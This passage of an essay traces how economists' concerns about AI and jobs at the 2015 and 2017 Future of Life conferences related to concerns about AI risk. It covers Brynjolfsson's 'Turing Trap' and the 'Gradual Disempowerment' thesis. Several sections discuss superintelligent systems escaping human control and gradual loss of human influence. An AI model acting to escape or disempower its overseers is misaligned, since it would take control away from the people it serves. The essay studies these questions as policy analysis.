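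The job estimate held up fairly well in review as a local figure, but it is about half as large for the country as a whole, and the wage estimate shrank a great deal both locally and nationally. The total effect was also modest. The United States added only about one robot per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007, which implies a loss of about 0.2 percentage points of employment over 17 years. These were factory robots, and to extend the results to AI, Brynjolfsson quoted a forecast from a 2016 report by AI100, a long-running Stanford study of AI, that AI would affect cognitive jobs in much the way that robots had affected manufacturing. Because that link is a forecast, the robot estimates are decent evidence that machines can reduce employment and wages but little evidence of how much AI will.

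Alexander wrote that most of the economists at the conference seemed "pretty convinced" that technological unemployment was important and already happening. After a friend pointed out that economists who go to AI conferences might be a biased sample, he looked at the IGM panel, the University of Chicago's regular survey of prominent economists. He found the panel uncertain but leaning the same way, which surprised him because he had expected economists to dismiss the idea. The panel, though clearly less sure than the economists at Asilomar, is a better guide to the profession's views.

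Some AI researchers, however, thought the economists were too cautious. The journalist Cade Metz, who covered the conference for Wired, reported that several "rock stars" of the field had approached McAfee after his talk and told him he was "low-balling" the rate of change.

### The remedies

McAfee's talk returned to the polarisation of the job market. According to the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *The Latest on Tech, Jobs, and Wages from Andrew McAfee* (2017), he traced it back over the previous 40 years. He thought it could lead to unrest, and told the audience that "people are going to rise up well before the machines do". He also thought the trend could be reversed, and proposed education reform, less regulation and larger earned income tax credits.

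The earned income tax credit, which tops up the pay of people in low-paid work, was an addition to the playbook McAfee had presented in San Juan. Under a hypothetical credit of 40% on the first $10,000 of earnings, someone who earns $10,000 would receive $4,000 and someone who earns nothing would receive nothing. A basic income of $4,000 would pay them both. The credit therefore rewards work, but it helps only if work is available. If the AI researchers who approached McAfee were right about the speed of change, this part of his plan would suffer most.

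McAfee opposed a basic income. Metz reports that he believed it would remove the incentive for entrepreneurship and other activity that creates new jobs. Metz describes the policy as a living wage for anyone left out of the workforce. McAfee's objection is strong against that version, because people would lose the payment when they took a job. It is weaker against a payment that everyone keeps whatever they earn, although the taxes to fund it might still discourage work.

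Education had enthusiastic support at the conference. Alexander was surprised by how many people there seemed to believe that unemployed truck drivers could learn to code. He wanted to ask the panel how this would work when 30% to 50% of children fail high-school algebra, but the discussion had moved on by the time he found that figure.

Brynjolfsson's list was much longer, with 17 items, and began with universal basic income. It also included the earned income tax credit, the minimum wage, education, competition policy, taxes on income, wealth and property, infrastructure, trade, occupational licensing, and "Distributed Capital (Robot) Ownership", which would give more people a share in the machines. This last proposal addresses the split between capital and labour, which McAfee's proposals had again left out.

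Brynjolfsson called the items "Design Parameters for Mindful Optimists". Mindful optimism is his term for the view that AI can bring broad prosperity, but only if people choose policies that spread it. He contrasted it with "Unconditional Optimism". He argued that technology would keep accelerating while skills, organisations and institutions lagged behind, so business as usual would not be enough. Most of the items are parameters in the sense that a government could turn them up or down, but the slide rarely indicates which. For example, it includes intellectual property protection without saying whether it should be stronger or weaker. A free-market economist and a socialist could therefore accept most of the list and still disagree about how to set each item.

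### The Asilomar AI Principles

The conference also produced 23 principles for the development of AI. The Future of Life Institute's *A Principled AI Discussion in Asilomar* (2017) describes how the organisers developed them. They reviewed existing reports on the opportunities and threats of AI, condensed the views into a draft list, and surveyed attendees before the meeting. Small groups then discussed the revised list at Asilomar and sometimes produced several competing versions of one principle. In a final survey, the organisers asked everyone how much they supported each version, and kept only principles that at least 90% of participants supported.

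Three of the principles in the Future of Life Institute's *Asilomar AI Principles* (2017) are about economics:

- **Research funding** (principle 2) calls for research on, among other things, how to grow prosperity through automation "while maintaining people's resources and purpose".
- **Shared benefit** (principle 14) holds that AI "should benefit and empower as many people as possible".
- **Shared prosperity** (principle 15) holds that the prosperity AI creates "should be shared broadly, to benefit all of humanity".

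The wording of principle 2 is very close to the title of the Friday session and the question on Brynjolfsson's opening slide, so some influence is likely, but FLI does not credit him or any other individual with the text in its account of the drafting. *Artificial Intelligence and Income Inequality* (Conn, 2017), which explained the shared prosperity principle for FLI that March, quotes Brynjolfsson on technology and inequality, but from an earlier interview with MIT Technology Review. FLI's account also does not list him or McAfee as a signatory. Their attendance doesn't show that they endorsed the principles, since each principle needed support from only 90% of participants.

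Alexander thought most of the principles were "generic platitudes", citing the idea that everyone should benefit from AI. The shared prosperity principle leaves out who should share, how much and by what means. McAfee and Brynjolfsson could both support it while disagreeing about basic income, and so could someone who expected growth to spread the gains without any policy. In *Getting democracy wrong*, Blue and Hogan object to the process more than the wording. They compare the principles with the 1975 Asilomar meeting on genetic engineering, where scientists drew up rules for their own field, and argue that this model limits the public's role in the decisions.

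In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI January, 2017 Newsletter* (2017), the organisers expressed the modest hope that the principles would provide material for discussion and "aspirational goals". Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended, told Gizmodo that it made sense to set some norms early instead of leaving AI to a market focused on efficiency and profit. Bengio argued more specifically that the gains should be shared because people in a violent and unequal society are more likely to misuse AI. Some participants also seem to have cared about the discussions, since Alexander heard that people at other tables did "everything short of come to blows".

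California's legislature endorsed the principles in August 2018, and Kumar (2018), in *FLI August, 2018 Newsletter*, reported that the vote was unanimous. Supporters can fairly count this as influence, though the unanimity suggests that the endorsement would not cost anyone money.

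## How worries about jobs related to worries about AI risk

The Asilomar principles cover both shared prosperity and the control of self-improving AI. Brynjolfsson and McAfee kept the two subjects further apart. The text of Brynjolfsson's slides from both conferences doesn't mention machines escaping human control, though he was speaking on economics each time and had little reason to raise it. The IDE's summary of his 2017 talk includes the question of who will control the technology, but this seems to mean which people. In the last chapter of their 2014 book, he and McAfee mention self-aware machines and the futurist Ray Kurzweil's "singularity", and treat both as a long way off.

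### What each founder said about AI risk

In October 2014, Elon Musk compared building AI to "summoning the demon". McAfee discussed such fears in a post on his Financial Times blog, quoted in Afflictor's *How Far Off Is The Demon?*. He granted that computers had recently shown superhuman ability at tasks such as recognising street signs, but thought the demon was in all probability a long way away. He called the alarm "at best needless and at worst counterproductive".

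He then seems to have softened his view. Afflictor's *I Kept Hearing Variations Of 'Quicker Than We Thought'* quotes another of his posts, about a group that had met largely to discuss AI safety, and describes it as a partial reconsideration. That may well have been the San Juan meeting. If so, the AI researchers there, whom he had doubted, somewhat changed his mind, at least about the speed of progress.

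Brynjolfsson's view at the time is harder to determine, because the main evidence is a text with 17 authors. He was on the panel that wrote the 2016 report of AI100, the Stanford study he quoted at Asilomar. The panel found "no cause for concern that AI is an imminent threat to humankind", because nobody had built machines with lasting goals of their own (AI100, 2016). The report's *Overview* went further and described a race of superhuman robots as not on the horizon "or probably even possible".

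Tegmark, in a news article that gotcha! reposted, called that last claim controversial and said some AI researchers found it too pessimistic. Russell agreed that there was no imminent threat but questioned whether the report was too rosy. The panel and FLI could both be right, because the panel was looking about 15 years ahead at a typical North American city, while FLI was concerned about a danger that might be decades away.

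The same report is much gloomier about work. AI100's *Employment and Workplace* considers it highly unlikely that AI will replace all human jobs within a generation. In the long run, however, it expects that a majority of citizens may find their labour worth too little to pay for an acceptable standard of living. It calls for a political response, possibly including a basic income, and warns that otherwise a small group at the top may take the gains. The chapter cites three of Brynjolfsson's publications, so his influence is easier to see there than in the remark about superhuman robots. The two passages are in some tension, because machines that left most people unable to earn a living from mental work would have to be very capable, even if each was specialised and none was superhuman in general.

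Brynjolfsson gave a clearer answer in November 2022, in Brookings' *The Turing Trap*, a public conversation with the economist Anton Korinek. He shared some of the concerns about alignment, the problem of getting an AI system's goals to match people's. He had discussed it with Bostrom, Tegmark and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing advocate of research on the dangers of superintelligence. Alignment had turned out to be harder than he had expected, because people struggle to define what they want, and a superintelligent machine could turn a small error into an outcome that is hard to undo. He was glad people were working on it but didn't consider it the most immediate challenge.

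### Two open letters

The Future of Life Institute's 2015 open letter called for research on making AI robust and beneficial, in fields from economics to computer security. This was mild enough for people to sign whether or not they took superintelligence seriously, so a signature is little evidence of the signer's views on AI risk.

Brynjolfsson and McAfee launched their own letter on 4 June 2015. In an e-mail quoted by Irving Wladawsky-Berger, a former IBM executive, Brynjolfsson said that a small group had met in Silicon Valley to discuss how technology was changing the economy, and decided that the effects on wealth and income were already significant. The letter therefore originated separately from FLI's, but some of the same people were involved. The 16 signatories listed in MIT Technology Review's *Open Letter on the Digital Economy* include Manyika, who had spoken in San Juan, and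 Mustafa Suleyman of DeepMind, who had been on the organising committee.

In their letter, the economists asked governments for the policies in McAfee's San Juan playbook, plus changes to trade. They asked business leaders for ways of organising companies that create opportunity as well as profit, and they called for more research on the economic and social effects of digital technology. They left taxes and transfers, along with "how democracy can and should function", for a longer conversation. They dismissed the question of whether robots will eat our jobs because it assumes people are powerless to shape how technology affects work. The letter does not mention loss of control over AI.

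The research agendas are more alike than the letters. The economists wanted to study basic income, better measures than GDP, and "when and in what order" jobs would be automated. All three topics are in FLI's research priorities document from that January, the last in almost the same words, so either the economists borrowed from it or the same people influenced both. The economists also wanted to find business models in which technology complements labour, a topic with no counterpart in FLI's document. FLI later listed the economists' letter among its own open letters, on a page titled *Digital Economy Open Letter* (2016).

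The letter was also meant to show that technology should not be "demonized or thwarted", according to MIT IDE's *Technology is Good Economic News, Not an Enemy* (2015), a blog post evidently by McAfee. The post cites a study of fishermen in Kerala, India, who began using mobile phones in the late 1990s. They could find out where fish was selling, prices in different markets converged, and waste disappeared. Someone who expects technology to bring similar gains to billions of poor people has good reason to worry that alarm about AI will slow it down, which may be what McAfee meant by "counterproductive".

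### Did superintelligence distract from jobs?

One view is that harm to workers is close and superintelligence is remote, so time spent on superintelligence is taken from helping workers. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese technology company Baidu, came close to this view at a machine learning symposium in December 2015. Conn (2015), in *The AI Wars*, reports that Ng compared worrying about human-level AI to worrying about the difficulties of travel to Alpha Centauri, and then became the strongest advocate in the room for tackling unemployment. Yann LeCun, who ran AI research at Facebook and also thought human-level AI was distant, was less worried about jobs because the world had recovered from the job losses caused by steam power. Brynjolfsson and Ng replied that technology was now moving much faster.

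Toby Walsh, an AI researcher in Australia, held a similar combination of views. *AAAI Safety Workshop Highlights* (Conn, 2016) describes a talk in which he argued that an intelligence explosion might never happen and closed with his concerns about weapons and job loss. A person can therefore consistently doubt that AI will cause a catastrophe and still worry about jobs. But the claim about distraction also requires one concern to have grown at the other's expense, and Ng himself said he was glad that other people were studying the ethics of AI.

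There is little evidence that worries about jobs and worries about AI risk compete for attention. Between 2015 and 2017, the first gained support among economists and the second among AI researchers. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi later tested for a trade-off in public opinion in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In survey experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain, they showed some participants headlines about AI catastrophe. Those participants became more worried about catastrophe and no less worried about present harms. This is good evidence about public opinion, but the two concerns could still compete for legislators' time or foundations' money, which are more obviously limited than people's capacity for worry.

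In February 2016 the two groups discussed jobs on the same stage, at the annual conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) in Phoenix. According to a short press account, *High-powered panel tackles the big question* (2016), Walsh chaired a panel of Brynjolfsson, Bostrom, Moshe Vardi and Oren Etzioni, who led the Allen Institute for AI. Tegmark joined them when Vardi asked for help with a question. Vardi called the promise of new jobs for humans "vacuous". Brynjolfsson was more hopeful and cited a McKinsey study in which machines could do some of the work in 60% of jobs but all of the work in only 5%.

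The people best known for worrying about superintelligence were the most relaxed about unemployment. Bostrom suggested striving for things outside the economic system, and Tegmark thought people might need to drop the obsession that everyone needs a job. Two months earlier, at the symposium where Ng spoke, Bostrom had pointed out that aristocrats, children and retirees enjoy life without work. So the disagreement was about more than timing, since Bostrom and Tegmark thought the end of work could be good if people stayed in control of the machines, while Brynjolfsson later explained that it could threaten people's power even then.

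### One cause, different thresholds

Both worries grow as AI becomes more capable, so they can seem like one worry at different stages. Korinek put a version of this idea to Brynjolfsson in 2022, suggesting that if engineers made AI less like a human agent, they might both protect workers and reduce the risk of a takeover. Brookings records that Brynjolfsson agreed that machines that differ from people and depend on them could help to "leave humans in charge".

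The common cause explains why the same people kept meeting, but one harm can grow without the other. A narrow program that reads X-rays could put radiologists out of work without having any goals that might conflict with ours, and a superintelligent system in a laboratory could be dangerous before any employer had used it. Job losses depend on price, regulation and how quickly firms reorganise, while loss of control depends more on the system's abilities and goals.

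The remedies for the two worries can also conflict. Brynjolfsson told Korinek that he would love technology to advance even faster, and that the solution was for society to adapt faster. Four months later FLI published its "pause letter", which called for a pause of at least six months in training any system more powerful than GPT-4, OpenAI's new language model. The letter asked both whether we should automate away all the jobs and whether we should risk losing control of our civilisation. FLI was by then using both worries to argue for a policy that someone with Brynjolfsson's view of progress would have reason to resist.

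### Did economics bring in the sceptics?

Alexander offered a more tactical explanation in Slate Star Codex, describing Asilomar as a successful effort to make AI safety research respectable. The organisers invited people to a few days on nearer-term topics, such as autonomous weapons and biased algorithms, with an afternoon on superintelligence in the middle. Guests could tell their friends that they had come for the nearer-term topics and happened to be there when Musk spoke. Many prominent researchers who had been publicly sceptical of superintelligence came, and heard other prominent people applauded for wanting to break the taboo on safety research.

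Ng fits this story well, since he was on the Asilomar panel about automation and work thirteen months after the remark about Alpha Centauri. But Alexander was writing partly as a joke, and as a guest he could see the programme's effect better than the motives behind it. Economics had as much time in San Juan as the other themes, and FLI paid for a little research on it, which would have been unnecessary if the topic were only a lure. Alexander also doubted how deep the new consensus went, and thought the conference had created common knowledge that everyone agreed, in a way "not entirely constrained" by whether they did.

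The economists may have been among the sceptics whom the meetings influenced. McAfee appears to have changed his mind a little after hearing how fast AI was advancing, and Brynjolfsson came to think alignment was harder than he had assumed. There is less sign that the economists influenced the people worried about AI risk. In 2016, Bostrom and Tegmark spoke about unemployment much as if they had never heard the argument about bargaining power.

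### When workers lose their value, do they lose power?

Brynjolfsson made that argument in "The Turing Trap", a 2022 essay in the journal *Daedalus*. The name refers to Alan Turing's proposal to call a machine intelligent if people can't distinguish its conversation from a human's. A machine that passes such a test for a whole job makes the worker unnecessary, so wages fall and the gains go to whoever owns the machine. Brynjolfsson prefers augmentation, his word for machines that complement workers. He thinks it also creates more wealth overall, since a perfect imitation of existing work only makes existing products cheaper.

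The trap is that people without economic value have nothing to bargain with. Workers who are needed can strike or take another job. Brookings quotes Brynjolfsson as saying that workers no longer needed for production are "at the mercy" of other people's benevolence, and history gives little reason to count on that. This also answers Bostrom's examples, because aristocrats owned the land, children have parents, and retirees have votes and pension rights in countries that still depend on their working children.

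Brynjolfsson blamed three groups for the push to build machines that imitate people. Engineers find it inspiring to match a human, managers find it easier to replace a task than to invent one, and American governments tax labour more heavily than capital, although the rates had been equal in 1986. He wanted to tax the two equally and leave the detailed choices to firms. His favourite counterexample was Cresta, a company whose software advises call-centre staff while they talk to customers. In a study with Lindsey Raymond, he found that the least experienced workers gained the most.

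Korinek objected that augmentation may only be a stage. Suppose a product takes ten steps of an hour each. If machines do nine of them almost instantly, a worker can finish ten products in the time that one used to take, and labour becomes more valuable as long as customers want the extra products. Once machines can do the tenth step too, the employer no longer needs the worker. Brynjolfsson accepted much of this. He expected people to remain indispensable for a few decades, but thought they would then need institutions to preserve their political power without economic leverage. He called this "very tricky" and did not think it was the challenge of 2022 "or even 2030".

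In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and four colleagues start roughly where Brynjolfsson stopped. They argue that economies, states and cultures serve people reasonably well partly because they need people as workers, consumers, taxpayers, soldiers and officials. Competition pushes firms and governments to replace people in each of these roles as AI becomes cheaper and better. A government that gets its revenue from automated firms and its security from automated weapons has less reason to listen to citizens. Citizens then find it harder to regulate the firms, so losing influence in one area makes losing it in others more likely. Kulveit and his colleagues think this could end in an irreversible loss of human influence, and possibly in extinction, without any AI system rebelling.

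In Brynjolfsson's version of the argument, the owners of the machines still hold power, while in Kulveit's they may lose it too, because a company that delegates decisions to AI can beat one whose owners insist on making them slowly themselves. This turns an argument about inequality into one about AI risk, and it is the closest link between the two subjects.

It is also the hardest to test. Oil states are a partial comparison, since their governments can live on revenue that takes few workers to produce. Many of them are autocracies, but Norway, which was a stable democracy before it found oil, has remained one. This suggests that good institutions can outlast a government's dependence on its citizens' labour, at least if the institutions come first. Yet Norway still relies on its citizens to serve as officials, judges and soldiers, and the argument about AI is that machines might replace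 them too. A more general reply is that AI systems that did what people wanted could warn them of the drift and help to reverse it. That makes the technical problem of alignment more important to the economic argument, because the quality of this help would depend on how well the systems were aligned.

### Remedies that assume human control

The founders' answers to mass unemployment at Asilomar included redistribution, shared ownership of robots and, in the last resort, revolt. Each depends on people keeping some control. Redistribution requires a government that can collect taxes from the owners of machines. A share in a robot company is a legal claim, worth only as much as the courts' ability to uphold it and the company's ability to direct its robots. The Alaskan dividend works partly because oil has no aims of its own that could conflict with its owners' aims.

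Revolt is the least reliable of the three. Uprisings have often succeeded because soldiers refused to fire or strikes stopped production, but a ruler with obedient machines could do without soldiers and workers. Revolt could therefore fail even when humans control AI perfectly, if only a few people hold that control. Redistribution and shared ownership could then survive only if those few allowed it. None of the three would work against a superintelligent system that had escaped human control.

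Safety research need not come first in every budget. Suppose there is a 90% chance that people keep control of AI, and a 50% chance that they share the gains widely if they do. The chance of broadly shared prosperity is then 45%. Raising the chance of keeping control to 95% would increase it to 47.5%, while raising the chance of sharing the gains to 60% would increase it to 54%. The better investment depends on how likely each failure is and how much the money would reduce that likelihood. This calculation leaves out how bad each failure would be. Permanently losing control of AI would be much worse than an unequal society that can still change its laws.

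Workers' bargaining power is another reason to start on the economic side early. If it will shrink as machines improve, workers are more likely to win a lasting share of the machines while employers still need them. The 2015 letter had postponed taxes and transfers to the longer term. Brynjolfsson's later argument implies that workers would be less able to demand them by then.

### The two subjects since 2020

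Brynjolfsson had left MIT for Stanford by March 2021, when *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, 2021) listed him there. He and Manyika were both on the steering committee of the AI Index, which grew out of AI100 and measures AI progress each year.

In September 2025 Brynjolfsson published *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI* with Korinek and Ajay Agrawal, who had been on the San Juan panel with him. It names nine grand challenges, including growth, income distribution, human well-being, safety risks and the concentration of decision-making power. The agenda fills much of the gap in FLI's 2015 document, which had left economics out of its long-term priorities. It also makes catastrophe a proper subject for economists, who can study, for example, how much risk is worth accepting for faster growth. But it still treats safety as one topic among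 several, whereas someone like Yudkowsky would say all the others depend on it. The "We Must Act Now" statement of July 2026 suggests that Brynjolfsson does not think there are decades to spare.

McAfee has focused more on business and growth. His *Generally Faster* (2024), written for Google, argues that generative AI will affect the economy sooner than earlier technologies of similar importance did. It covers productivity and jobs, so it is weak evidence about whether he has changed his mind again about AI risk.

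Public statements on AI risk have varied in how much they cover economics. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction risk in May 2023, which Manyika signed, compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war and did not mention jobs. FLI's Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. Its list of concerns begins with "human economic obsolescence and disempowerment" and ends with human extinction.
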